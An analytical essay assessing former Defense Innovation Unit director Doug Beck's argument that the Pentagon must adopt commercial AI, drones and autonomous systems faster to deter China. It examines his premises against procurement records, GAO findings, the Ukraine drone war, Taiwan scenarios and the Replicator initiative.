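# Doug Beck's case for faster military adoption of commercial AI to deter China

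## Who Doug Beck is and what he argues

Doug Beck is a former Apple executive who directed the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the US military, from May 2023 to August 2025. He argues that the United States can deter China only if its armed forces adopt artificial intelligence, autonomous machines and other commercial technology much faster and in much larger quantities. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by making the attack look likely to fail or bring unacceptable losses. Commercial technology is technology that firms develop mainly for civilian markets or adapt from civilian products.

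Beck had worked in both commercial technology and the military before he became DIU's director. According to the biography in *DIU 3.0* (Beck, 2024), he spent 13 years at Apple, where he reported to the chief executive, Tim Cook. He is also a Navy Reserve captain who served in Iraq and Afghanistan with a joint special operations task force. He led DIU's reserve component from 2015, when the Pentagon founded the unit, until 2019.

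Beck left the directorship abruptly, and little has been made public about why. Breaking Defense's *Doug Beck out as DIU chief* (2025) reported the resignation and cited a defense official who said Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, would take over as acting director. DIU declined to comment, and Albon (2025), in *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns*, called the circumstances unclear. The explanations come from unnamed sources. Defense Department sources told Defense One that Beck resigned under political pressure, and one official said Beck had hoped to stay (*DIU leader exits, leaving behind a blueprint for faster tech*, 2025). The same article relays a Reuters report that Pentagon officials had raised concerns about his donations to Democrats.

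Nobody in these accounts describes a policy dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued two memos that year, one spreading DIU's contracting practices across the services and one letting brigade-level commanders buy drones. So the resignation is poor evidence for or against Beck's ideas.

In October 2025, Beck rejoined the board of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025). He had served on it from 2015 to 2023. According to the 21st Century China Center's profile, *Doug Beck*, he holds senior fellowships at the University of Tokyo and at Yale's school of global affairs, and belongs to a geopolitics council at the consultancy McKinsey.

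### How a prototype becomes a purchase

DIU looks for companies that can solve a particular military problem, pays them to build a prototype, and tries to get one of the armed services to buy the result. Many of these companies sell dual-use products, which have both civilian and military uses. DIU uses other transaction authority, a legal power to make prototype and follow-on agreements outside most ordinary procurement rules.

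In *Outpacing China*, his prepared testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Beck (2024) gives the example of a company that had never worked for the Pentagon, which DIU hired in 2021 to improve the cameras and eye-safe lasers that track and warn aircraft straying near Washington. The prototype worked, and in early 2023 it led to a production agreement worth $12.5 million, with a ceiling of $100 million. A separate Pentagon fund then added $16.8 million for the first batch, bringing deployment forward by several years.

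Without that extra money the company would have had to wait, and many companies can't. The services make most large purchases through programs of record, which have their own approved line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget. Beck told the committee that the budget process can add at least two years before a successful prototype becomes a program of record. The gap between a successful prototype and a funded production contract is called the "valley of death", and many small suppliers fail in it. Beck also complains of a muddled "demand signal", the information a buyer gives suppliers and investors about what it will buy and how much.

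He divides DIU's history into three phases. In the first, "DIU 1.0", the office built ties with a technology industry that had largely lost touch with the Pentagon. In the second, it tried to prove that commercial prototypes could solve real military problems quickly. Beck reports in his testimony that DIU awarded 450 prototype contracts worth $1.7 billion between June 2016 and September 2023, and that 62 prototypes led to follow-on awards, which he calls a transition rate of 51%. That rate presumably covers only finished projects, since 62 is about a seventh of 450. He puts the follow-on awards at $5.5 billion, but this is a sum of contract ceilings, and a ceiling can be eight times the size of the contract under it, as the camera deal shows.

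Beck himself doesn't treat these figures as success. In *DIU 3.0* he concedes that the services rarely adopted DIU's prototypes widely enough to affect the most important war plans. The third phase is supposed to fix that by aiming for what Beck calls "strategic impact", meaning that a project closes one of the gaps that matter most for deterring or winning a major war. DIU would no longer judge itself mainly by speed, private investment and the number of prototypes that found a buyer.

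### The argument in five premises

*DIU 3.0* is a ten-page paper that CNAS published in February 2024, while Beck was director of DIU. It sets out a plan that Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, had already approved, and Beck says it draws on more than 300 conversations with officials, companies, investors and members of Congress. Its proposals include placing DIU staff inside combat commands, working only on projects that a service has agreed to scale up, and hiring faster. Beck was also arguing for a larger role for his own office, so he had a stake in the paper's conclusions.

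Beck doesn't number his premises. Put in order, they run as follows.

1. China may be ready to attack Taiwan by 2027, while most of America's conventional military modernization arrives in the 2030s.
2. Commercial firms lead in most of the technologies that matter for military power.
3. The Pentagon's habits, more than any lack of technology or money, keep it from using what those firms make.
4. The war in Ukraine shows that such technology works in combat and that it changes fast.
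5. Therefore buying it faster and at scale strengthens deterrence.

For premise 2, Beck relies on the Pentagon's own list of 14 critical technology areas and says commercial companies lead progress in 11 of them. Richard Fontaine's foreword adds that US defense spending made up about 36% of the world's research and development in 1960 and 3.1% in 2019. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a share can shrink when everyone else spends more. But it does show that the Pentagon can no longer expect to set the direction of technology by itself. Neither figure measures how much work it takes to adapt a commercial product to survive a war. Beck partly allows for this. He calls the government laboratories and classified programs "critically important but not sufficient", and he wants commercial technology to complement rather than replace the traditional weapons makers.

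On premise 3, he says that unclear priorities hold back billions of dollars of willing private capital, which makes money look scarce when it isn't. Ruzic (2026) similarly concludes in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article that doesn't name Beck, that the American gap in military AI is "institutional, not technological".

The model project for premise 5 is Replicator, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023 as a plan to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Autonomous systems are machines, armed or unarmed, that carry out some tasks without continuous human control. "Attritable" means cheap enough that commanders can accept losing many of them. Beck called Replicator "a moonshot" and a perfect example of what the Pentagon had to do.

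Premise 5 follows from the first four only if Chinese leaders notice the new systems and believe they would make an invasion go worse. A military can buy new systems quickly without changing an adversary's calculation.

### Does the case depend on 2027?

The urgency comes from premise 1. Beck writes that China's leader, Xi Jinping, has ordered the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to be capable of invading Taiwan as early as 2027. In the same paragraph he says that conflict is "neither imminent nor inevitable". His footnote for the order cites a February 2023 Associated Press story headlined "CIA chief: China has some doubt on ability to invade Taiwan".

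The 2027 date was circulating before that. Fox News connects it with the "Davidson window", a name that goes back to a 2021 warning from the head of US Indo-Pacific Command. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had given the readiness order, and many people in Washington came to treat 2027 as the year of the war.

That was a misreading, because an order to be ready only sets what generals should build and train for. They may not meet the goal, and Xi may not want to fight even if they do. Every large military prepares for wars its government has not decided to start. At most, the readiness date is when Xi hopes to begin having the option.

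The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), published in March, finds that China's leadership has no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no "fixed timeline for achieving unification," though China publicly ties that goal to 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. US intelligence agencies expect Beijing to prefer unification without force. The assessment describes the PLA's progress toward the capabilities for an invasion as steady but uneven, and says Chinese officials recognize that a landing would carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

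This doesn't contradict what Beck wrote. Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reports the finding alongside the Pentagon's view, from late 2025, that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027. Both can be true, because the first is about plans and the second is about capability. Liang (2026), who does not mention Beck, says only that the new assessment contradicts "a widespread interpretation" of what Burns said, in *U.S. Intelligence*, a note for the Arms Control Association.

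Some people think the agencies are too relaxed. The Washington Times (2026) cited China experts who called the assessment's judgment on 2027 faulty. They may be right, since outsiders can observe shipbuilding and exercises much more easily than a leader's intentions. That uncertainty gives Beck a better argument than the 2027 date does, because a government can change its mind in months, while a new class of submarine takes a decade or more. A military that waits for evidence of a decision will therefore start too late.

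A speaker at a Brookings (2025) event on defense spending took roughly this position. The speaker did not think China could invade at the time, or was really planning to in 2027, but still wanted more robotic systems in the Western Pacific to help fend off an attempt. One can therefore support much of the remedy without accepting the 2027 deadline.

The other half of premise 1, the gap until the 2030s, has held up better. Beck points out that many of the Pentagon's major weapons programs will not deliver until early in that decade, and that the nuclear submarines in the pact with Britain and Australia come in the 2030s and 2040s. Efforts to rebuild American chip production and to move supply chains out of China are slow too. These delays don't depend on Xi's timetable, but the premise also assumes that today's forces are too weak to deter China in the meantime, and the intelligence assessment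 gives mixed evidence for that. If Chinese officials already see a high risk of failure, deterrence is working to some degree without the systems Beck wants. But the same finding also supports him, because the prospect of American intervention is part of what worries them.

Beck now puts more emphasis on the longer term. In *The Pentagon's $1.5 Trillion Ask*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from November 2026, he describes China as a challenge "over the near and especially the longer term". He lists it with Russia, Iran and North Korea among the outside threats to the international order, and he also puts heavy emphasis on damage from within, including American actions that strain alliances. He includes the management of AI in a broader category of dangers to all of humanity. With 2027 only weeks away, the longer-term framing is easier to defend than his 2024 claim that time was "dangerously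 short".

Official strategy has also changed since *DIU 3.0*, which relies on the 2022 National Defense Strategy. That strategy treated China as the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the Pentagon measured its forces. The 2026 strategy puts the homeland and the Western Hemisphere first and deterring China in the Indo-Pacific second, according to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* (2026). Its tone is also softer, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026), and it calls for deterrence "through strength, not confrontation".

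The document still ranks China second, which is a high priority, and it also calls for a much stronger defense industry. But Beck can no longer cite official strategy for the claim that China comes before everything else. Ruzic argues that the ranking hardly matters for procurement, since the new priorities, such as stopping drug traffickers, need the same autonomous systems and the same quick adaptation. This argument defends premise 3 but doesn't support the claim about Taiwan.

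### DIU since Beck left

Beck considered DIU's place in the hierarchy very important. In April 2023 Austin made the office report directly to him, and Congress wrote the arrangement into law that December. Beck thought this gave DIU the standing to remove obstacles that a more junior office could not.

The arrangement has since become less clear. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (2026) announced that it had become a "Field Activity", a status meant to give it lasting authorities of its own, and that it would belong to a group of innovation offices led by the chief technology officer, Michael. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* uses the phrase "operationally aligned under the CTO". (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, although legally changing the name would require an act of Congress.) DIU said its core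 mission had not changed.

The same announcement named Owen West, a former assistant secretary for special operations, as director. West cut DIU's seven technology portfolios to three: drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs" (networks that link sensors to weapons). In October 2026 he went on leave from DIU to run the Pentagon's portfolio of unmanned systems and to help set up a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*, reports that West's deputy, Travis Metz, a former venture investor who had led the Pentagon's billion-dollar Drone Dominance Program, became acting director. An unnamed official told Vincent that Metz reports directly to Hegseth and that DIU sits "in the same place" as before.

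## Why Beck thinks the Pentagon buys too slowly

Beck's complaint about slow buying matters only if commercial firms make what the military needs, which is his second premise. His main evidence is that commercial companies lead progress in 11 of the Pentagon's 14 critical technology areas. The 14 areas come from a 2022 memo by the Pentagon's research office, *USD(R&E) Technology Vision for an Era of Competition*, which doesn't identify who leads in any of them. It describes seven, including AI, microelectronics and space, as having "existing vibrant commercial sector activity". Three are specific to defense: hypersonic weapons, directed energy (lasers and microwaves), and integrated sensing and cyber. The other four, including quantum science and biotechnology, are emerging fields.

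Beck apparently reached 11 by leaving out the three defense-specific areas. Doing so treats every emerging field as commercially led, although the memo describes lively commercial activity in only seven areas. Seven would still be a good reason to buy from outside the defense industry, but it is half the list rather than nearly four-fifths.

Neither number measures military usefulness. The count gives renewable energy the same weight as hypersonic missiles, and it doesn't account for conditions that only a military faces. For example, few civilian customers need the networks the memo calls for, which must work in a "contested electromagnetic environment", meaning while an enemy is trying to jam them.

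The list is also out of date. McKenzie (2025) reports in *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cut it to six areas in November 2025. Hypersonics and directed energy are on the new list, so by Beck's method commercial firms would now lead in at most four of the six. Michael chose areas where he wanted results soon, so the change doesn't show that commercial firms' lead has shrunk.

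Commercial companies' lead in AI is hard to dispute. Steve Bowsher runs In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in start-ups for US intelligence agencies. At *Frontline Innovations*, a 2024 Council on Foreign Relations event with Beck, he said the best American AI would come from commercial companies, not traditional government contractors. Beck expects the wider commercial lead to last because companies that serve billions of consumers have to improve their products constantly.

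### Who pays for delay

If useful products exist, something must be stopping the Pentagon from buying them. Beck thinks officials guard against the wrong risks. Beck (2024), in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, asks Congress to accept more "process risk, financial risk, and reputational risk" in order to reduce the danger to missions and troops. (The cover of this House testimony carries the date May 2024, but it also names the 119th Congress, which first met in January 2025, and Beck cites documents from that spring. He evidently gave it in May 2025.)

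An official who approves a drone that fails may face an investigation and bad press, but one who spends three more years on reviews probably won't. If soldiers later go to war without the drone, nobody is likely to trace the loss back to those reviews. In *DIU 3.0*, Beck calls this transfer of risk to future soldiers "unforgivable".

At the Aspen Security Forum's July panel *Start Ups to the Rescue* (2024), Beck said the obstacle to faster buying is sometimes policy or law but "much more frequently it's culture". By culture he meant learned behavior, ego and the protection of turf, and he thought visible successes would change them.

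Tara Murphy Dougherty, another panelist and the head of the defense software company Govini, described an obstacle that sounds more like a rule than a habit. She said the Army was planning a ten-year, billion-dollar software contract entirely on cost-plus terms, under which the government reimburses a supplier's costs and adds a fee. She said no company backed by venture capital could bid. Beck could reply that someone in the Army chose those terms out of habit, but a bolder official would still have to rewrite the contract before Govini could compete.

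A more serious objection is that process risk and danger to soldiers are not always separate, because skipping a test of whether a weapon works can put troops in danger. Competition rules also have a purpose. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) that DIU's prototype agreements are generally not subject to the oversight that comes with ordinary procurement rules. If a company won its prototype agreement in a competition, the Pentagon can give it the production contract without holding another one, so a small competition can decide a very large purchase.

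Beck replies that officials can manage these risks, and his case is good when they are buying prototypes. A prototype is a kind of test, and DIU's awards average about $4.5 million, so a failure costs little by Pentagon standards. The existing rules haven't prevented waste either. In a separate paper on weapons buying, GAO describes wasteful Pentagon practices and suggests that commercial methods could reduce them "if thoughtfully applied". The case for moving quickly gets weaker as orders grow, because a defect can then ruin ten thousand missiles instead of one prototype.

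### What he asked Congress to change

Beck's most specific criticism was of the budget. Congress normally approves money well in advance and separates funds for research from funds for purchases. But in fiscal 2024 it gave DIU a new budget line of about $589 million that could be spent on development, testing and procurement. DIU's total funding rose to $983 million, more than five times the previous year's. Beck wanted to increase this flexible funding and extend it to the armed services.

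Beck's best example is a small drone for Army companies, units of up to 200 soldiers. DIU contributed $15 million of its flexible money, and Beck says the Army went from idea to first fielding in six months. He compares that with an average of two to five years for Middle Tier Acquisition, one of the Pentagon's faster ways to buy equipment.

The six months presumably began when DIU's funding or the prototype work did, rather than with the original idea, since a footnote in the testimony dates the Army's requirement to June 2023 and cites a September 2024 announcement of the chosen vendors. Small drones were an easy case because companies already sold them. The example does show that available funding can remove a long wait, but Beck was still working with the Army to secure money for larger numbers of drones.

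For the longer term, Beck proposed replacing programs of record with "portfolios of record", at least for technology that changes quickly. Congress would fund small drones in general, for example, instead of one model, so a manager could drop a model that had fallen behind and buy a better one. He argued that nobody can specify a product two or three years ahead "when it does not even exist yet".

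Christian Brose, chief strategy officer of the weapons start-up Anduril, made the same point in 2023 at the Aspen Security Forum's *Addressing Today's Threat & Ensuring Tomorrow's Edge*. He said that if someone had asked him 15 years earlier what he required of a mobile phone, he would now be carrying a magnificent flip phone.

Portfolios can make failures harder for Congress to see, a problem Beck only partly addresses. A legislator can see that a drone with its own budget line is failing and cut its funding, but a portfolio manager could hide the same failure by moving funds elsewhere. Beck wanted the services to guard against this by reporting to Congress in as much detail as DIU did.

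Beck also asked for faster technical hiring. DIU looks for people who understand both military operations and the technology business. He writes in *DIU 3.0* that many will accept a large pay cut, but few will wait months or years to learn whether they have the job. In 2024 he asked for the hiring powers that other agencies, such as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, already had. Congress granted expanded powers in the defense law for fiscal 2025, so this remedy was partly in place before his 2025 testimony.

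His last request, a changed relationship with Congress, is harder to write into law. He wanted legislators and officials to accept some failures together, so that a committee would not treat every unsuccessful prototype as a scandal. Congress also slows purchases by passing budgets late and relying on continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that extend existing funding. More courage inside the Pentagon wouldn't fix these delays, which can be "lethal" for a young company, according to Mela Louise Norman, a venture investor and former Pentagon official, in CNAS's *Defense Tech's Big Test* (2026).

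### Why investors hesitate

Beck said at the Council on Foreign Relations that there was "plenty of capital out there" from private investors. He thought the problem was that the Pentagon had been "a pretty lousy counterparty", or deal partner. Investors couldn't tell which projects mattered to it or which might lead to large orders. Part of the confusion comes from the number of Pentagon organizations a company can approach. Beck told the Aspen audience that 267 of them described themselves as innovation organizations.

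In a hypothetical case, a firm must spend $20 million to develop a sensor, and a production contract would pay it $150 million. If the chance of getting the contract is 10%, the expected payoff is $15 million, so the firm should not invest. At 30%, the expected payoff is $45 million, and the investment makes sense. The firm breaks even when the chance is a little over 13%.

Better information helps even if the Pentagon buys no more than before. Suppose half of such projects have a 10% chance of success and half have a 30% chance. An investor who can't tell them apart treats each as having a 20% chance and expects a profit of $10 million per project. With better information, the investor backs only the better half and expects $25 million per project, and the worse projects no longer use up money and engineers.

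The Pentagon could also raise the odds by promising to buy before it knows whether the sensor works, but that would move the risk from investors to taxpayers. Beck isn't asking for that. He said he wanted enough clarity for investors to price their risk, not zero risk or a guaranteed ten years of funding.

Beck said early defense spending started an American "flywheel" in which successful companies reward their investors, who then fund more companies. He said China, by contrast, tries to win through government-directed investment on a huge scale. Bowsher described how the flywheel should work in defense, with investors funding ten or more companies to solve one problem and the government trying products from three or four before buying heavily from the best.

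The contrast is real but exaggerated, because the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, created in 2022, now offers loans and loan guarantees to steer private money toward critical technologies. The American model still differs mainly in that private investors choose many of the companies and lose money when they choose badly.

Anduril, Beck's main success story at the event, also fits his second premise less well than it seems. In-Q-Tel supported the company before DIU worked with it, and Bowsher described it as more or less defense-only. Its growth shows that the Pentagon can open its market to new suppliers, but not that civilian markets already produce what the military needs.

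Beck accepted a need for caution about investors from hostile countries. He said the government has to know who is paying for sensitive work, but a company of five people will walk away if it has to report too much. Bowsher said In-Q-Tel places observers on its companies' boards, where they can steer founders away from Russian and Chinese offers. He added that money from Middle Eastern funds often came with conditions, such as building a factory there.

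Events since 2024 support part of Beck's account. Norman puts venture investment in defense and dual-use companies at roughly $40 billion in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure. Yet start-ups received only 1.3% of the value of Pentagon contract obligations that year, up from 0.6%, according to Brian Katz's *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (CNAS, 2026). As Beck said, start-ups had plenty of investment but few orders. But the investment boom weakens his claim that muddled signals hold investment back. Some investors may have been seeking returns from civilian customers, and some were presumably betting that the Pentagon would change.

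Katz also explains why enthusiasm inside the Pentagon may not be enough. A start-up may win yearly orders worth tens of millions of dollars and still fail to get $100 million or more in lasting funding, because paying for a new weapon usually means cutting an older program, whose supporters will resist. Beck names no program to cut in either *DIU 3.0* or the 2025 testimony. Calling the problem "culture" makes it sound as if everyone could gain from solving it, even though some older programs would lose money.

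The people who want the Pentagon to buy faster often stand to profit from it. Norman is a partner at a venture firm that invests in defense, and she asks Congress for longer purchase commitments and more government lending. Katz works for a venture-backed defense company and serves with DIU as a reservist. CNAS, whose board Beck rejoined in October 2025, published both essays in a series with corporate support. The opening pages of the Reagan Institute's report card on the country's defense innovation (2026) list a co-founder of Anduril, several investors and a Boeing vice president.

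Investors also have their own deadline, because venture funds typically have to return money within about ten years, as Norman explains. They face that deadline whether or not China is preparing for war, so their urgency is weak evidence of a military emergency. This objection applies more to an industry that shares Beck's position than to Beck himself. Norman concedes that people increasingly describe the market as "overheated". The investors' financial interest doesn't make the position wrong, but Congress should want evidence from people who don't gain from the sale.

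### What DIU's own record shows

By the time of the 2025 testimony, DIU had made 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion to 411 companies. Beck reports a cumulative transition rate of 56%, up from 51% a year earlier. He counts a transition when a successful prototype leads to a production or service contract with the government. The contract may be small, and the product need not have helped anyone in combat.

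GAO confirms that the earlier 51% covered only projects with at least one completed prototype. The 56% presumably does too, so it wouldn't cover everything DIU has funded.

DIU also usually missed its own target of making an award within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal. GAO found that 85% of the awards from fiscal 2016 through 2023 took longer than 90 days, with an average of about 172 days. In one project, two underwater drone prototypes were finished in 2019, but the Navy took until 2023 to sign a production contract for one of them. The Navy's delay supports Beck's complaint about the services, but DIU's slow awards are harder to blame on the services alone. Still, DIU's partners supplied more than 90% of the prototype money, which suggests that military customers wanted the work.

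GAO mainly criticized DIU for being unable to tell whether Beck's new strategy was succeeding. Beck had said the old measures no longer fit, and DIU planned to have new goals by February 2024. In September 2024, officials told GAO they still had no goals with measurable targets. DIU accepted all six of GAO's recommendations and said in May 2025 that a working group would set targets for its fiscal 2026 assessment. GAO still lists all six as open. The lack of targets weakens Beck's request for looser budget control, because he was asking Congress to judge results that DIU could not yet measure, though it doesn't prove that the strategy failed.

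### How much the Pentagon has adopted

Hegseth's November 2025 acquisition reform adopted Beck's view of risk almost word for word. The Cipher Brief summarizes one of its principles as "Increase acquisition risk to decrease operational risk". Under the plan, the Pentagon would abolish its old system for setting requirements and accept commercial products that meet 85% of a need, improving them later. It also promised suppliers longer demand signals.

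Axios' *Future of Defense* adds that the reform would discourage frivolous challenges from losing bidders. It also reports praise from start-ups, financiers and established contractors, who would likely benefit from faster Pentagon buying.

Portfolios of record have made less progress. TBPN Digest's *Hegseth's defense acquisition reform is Christmas come early for defense tech startups* (2025), which summarizes an interview with investor Katherine Boyle, describes portfolio managers who could move money within 60 days if a product disappointed. But Katz wrote that many reforms existed "more on paper than in portfolios", and in May 2026 he was still asking for more flexible budget categories.

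The services and the Pentagon's leaders also disagree about what to buy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, GAO reported in February 2026 that the services' technology plans were often outdated or out of line with the Pentagon's, and recommended that the technology chief review their research budgets. The services objected that this would restrict their autonomy too much. Clearer priorities may thus require more central control, which could add another layer of review to a process Beck wants to speed up.

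The Pentagon's signals of future demand have changed most visibly in missiles. It plans to buy more than 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles in three years, starting in 2027, and its acquisition chief, Michael Duffey, credits the reform in *Low Cost Munitions, Higher Quantity Ships*. It also plans to buy at least 500 hypersonic missiles a year from a company called Castelion, and up to 12,000 over five years if the weapon passes its tests, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The test requirement is a sensible answer to the worry about speed, because investors can see a large order ahead while the military can still reject a missile that doesn't work. A CSIS expert told the newspaper that start-ups had shown they could build cheaply and now had to prove their products met Pentagon standards. The purchases also depend on funding from Congress.

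## What Ukraine and Replicator show about speed and scale

Beck's fourth premise is that the war in Ukraine shows commercial technology works in combat and changes fast. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2024, he summed up the war's lessons as "three big yeses, a huge challenge, and a not yet".

Beck thought nobody could still doubt that commercial technology was valuable in battle, citing satellites, AI that analyzes satellite data, drones, and targeting reports from ordinary citizens. He also found it easier to introduce an ally to a company than to hand over a weapon from a US program of record. He said experts often had to accompany equipment, which is why the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) placed a specialist with the American group that coordinates aid to Ukraine.

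Electronic warfare, the contest to jam an enemy's radio signals and protect one's own, was a huge challenge. Beck said the United States had not yet adopted commercial technology widely enough to deter Russia or China, and that orders were too small to give companies a return. Some firms whose products were working in Ukraine had laid off staff during the war.

Even Beck didn't present Ukraine as a case of successful deterrence. Ukraine built most of its drones after Russia invaded. The war can show that drones inflict heavy losses on an invader, but not that a government will decide against invading because it expects to face them.

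### How jamming makes a drone obsolete

A small attack drone usually depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's steering commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. Many drones also navigate by satellite signals, which are very faint by the time they reach the ground. A jammer drowns out these signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies.

A jammer on the target has an advantage over a distant pilot because, in open air, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometers from the drone and an equally powerful jammer on the target is 100 meters from it. The jammer is 100 times closer, so its signal is 10,000 times stronger than the pilot's when it reaches the drone. The pilot loses control in the last seconds of the attack, when steering matters most.

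The drone's makers can move to a frequency the jammer doesn't cover, or make the radio hop between frequencies. They can replace the radio link with an optical fiber that unspools behind the drone, or add software that keeps following a target after the pilot picks it. Each fix lasts until the enemy records the new signal or captures a drone and finds a counter. Beck said electronic warfare in Ukraine was changing on a "three months, three weeks, three days pattern", while the Pentagon was used to waiting three to ten years before updating a weapon.

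For example, suppose an army orders 10,000 drones with fixed radios, and they arrive evenly over 20 weeks. If the enemy learns to jam them after six weeks, the last 7,000 will be out of date when they arrive. New software might fix them within days, but a new antenna would need parts and a workshop. In *Small UAS and Counter-Small UAS*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Beck (2025) argued that the Pentagon had to update its drones and counter-drone defenses "within weeks or even days", or they could be obsolete before they were built.

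Speed and scale therefore conflict more than Beck usually acknowledges. Large orders lower prices and keep suppliers in business, but each one carries the risk that the design will soon be outdated. The Pentagon can reduce that risk by buying drones with replaceable radios and software, and by paying for factory capacity as well as finished drones. Beck's proposed portfolios of record would also help by letting managers switch designs.

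### LaPlante's objection

In late 2022, William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, drew a very different lesson from the war. Kirchhoff (2023), in *A Requiem for Defense Innovation?*, quotes him as saying that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much in Ukraine". He said that what mattered was "hardcore production of really serious weaponry". He told listeners to respond to an exciting story about a DIU project by asking when it would go into production, how many the Pentagon would get, what each would cost and how it would work against China.

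LaPlante was attacking DIU and its admirers, not responding to Beck, who became its director months later. His criticism had considerable merit. Ukraine needed huge quantities of artillery shells and air-defense missiles, and no small commercial drone can shoot down a ballistic missile.

Christopher Kirchhoff, who helped found DIU, replies that Ukrainian commanders relied on smartphones, secure messaging apps, the Starlink satellite network and commercial drones. He adds that both armies used commercial technology with advanced conventional weapons. A cheap drone that finds a target makes a howitzer more useful, so Ukraine didn't have to choose between the two the way LaPlante implied.

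Drones have become far more important since LaPlante spoke. According to Beck's testimony, Ukraine went from using a few thousand a month, mostly for surveillance, to more than 150,000 a month, mostly for attack. It made about two million in 2024 and was on track for nearly three million in 2025. It planned to make more than seven million in 2026, or about 19,000 a day.

LaPlante was still right about production. Ukraine's drones matter so much because its factories and workshops make millions of them. The jibe at Silicon Valley was also fairer than one might expect. Adam Bry, who runs the American drone maker Skydio, conceded in 2024 that US drones had a reputation in Ukraine for working less well than others. The successful drones often contain Chinese parts. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, writes that both Ukraine and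 Russia build millions of drones a year from cheap, mass-produced Chinese components.

The war therefore strongly supports using civilian technology, but it offers less support for relying on American technology companies. Beck seems to have recognized this problem. Under a project called Artemis, DIU obtained prototypes of long-range attack drones from four suppliers in four months, and two of the suppliers had Ukrainian partners.

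### Would it work for Taiwan?

To invade Taiwan, China would have to send slow, hard-to-hide ships across a strait about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest point. Ukraine has almost no navy, yet it used missiles and drone boats to push Russian warships out of much of the Black Sea. Taiwan's defenders would need to sink enough transports to make the landing fail, but they wouldn't need a fleet to match China's.

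The Washington Times (2025) reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, wants to create a "hellscape" of drones around the Taiwan Strait, so dense and deadly that Chinese forces could barely operate there. Even drones that miss could be useful if China used up expensive interceptors on them.

But most of the drones in Ukraine's totals couldn't do this job from a distance. The Pentagon's program for small attack drones tested its long-distance models at 15 kilometers in 2026, and the Taiwan Strait is nearly nine times as wide. Taiwanese troops could use such drones against landing craft near a beach, but not against ships leaving Chinese ports. A drone that flies farther needs more fuel and usually costs more. A drone meant to sink large ships also needs a much bigger warhead, because a charge that wrecks a tank will rarely sink a large ship.

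The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) raises the question of whether the systems the Pentagon chose have enough range for the Indo-Pacific and can operate in its weather. The Pentagon's inspector general was still investigating these matters in January 2026. The briefing also reports a concern that spending on drones could reduce funding for munitions and long-range anti-ship missiles. That would be a bad trade for Taiwan, though Pentagon officials insist that the new systems supplement expensive weapons rather than replace them.

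Supply is a bigger problem. Ukraine receives aid overland from friendly neighbors, while China could blockade Taiwan. China would also stop selling parts to its enemies. Beck told Congress that China makes more than a hundred drones for every American one, and that components from elsewhere often cost three to five times as much as Chinese ones. China had already disrupted American companies that supply the US military.

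If both sides can use cheap drones, the advantage may go to China, which has more factories. That possibility undercuts one of the main slogans for buying drones in bulk, the 2023 promise by Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, to counter "the PLA's mass with mass of our own". Beck's answer was to certify more suppliers that avoid Chinese parts, pair drone companies with advanced manufacturers, and above all place bigger and steadier orders.

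Ukraine also has the grim advantage of already being at war, so its crews find out every day which frequencies still work. DIU's staff can bring back lessons from Ukraine about Russian jammers, but American and Taiwanese engineers still have to guess how Chinese ones will behave, and China has good reason to hide its best jammers until fighting starts.

Taiwan would need large stocks of drones before a war because resupply might be impossible, but Ukraine's experience suggests that drones can become outdated within months. Beck's demand for rapid updates is the right response, though it is much harder to meet on a blockaded island. His case is strongest for drones already on Taiwan and for longer-range systems built for use at sea. Ukraine's daily output is a poor guide to how many of either the United States could deploy in a war over Taiwan.

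### What Replicator was supposed to do

Replicator gave Beck a chance to show that his approach could work at scale. Hicks, who announced it, wanted "multiple thousands" of systems in the field by August 2025. With combat power spread over many cheap machines, China would no longer have just a few obvious targets to attack. Replicator was also meant to give the Pentagon a process it could reuse, which is how it got its name.

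Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs led the steering group. DIU ran the team that carried out the work, and Beck chaired the working group under it, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative*. He was one of the main people responsible for Replicator, though he didn't control the armed services that had to buy and use the systems.

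The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on Replicator over two fiscal years. Its choices included the Switchblade 600, a flying munition that can circle before diving at a target, several surveillance drones, and an underwater vehicle. Seven companies were to supply software for command and for cooperation between machines. Much else remained secret, and some executives with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times that even they didn't know the target number.

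Beck contrasts the roughly 4,000 drones the Pentagon planned to buy in 2025 with the more than 4,000 that Ukraine made and used every day, but these are different kinds of machine. If $1 billion bought 4,000 systems, the average would be $250,000 each, including software and other program costs. Beck says many of the drones that now threaten American forces cost a few hundred dollars. The contrast still shows how small American production was.

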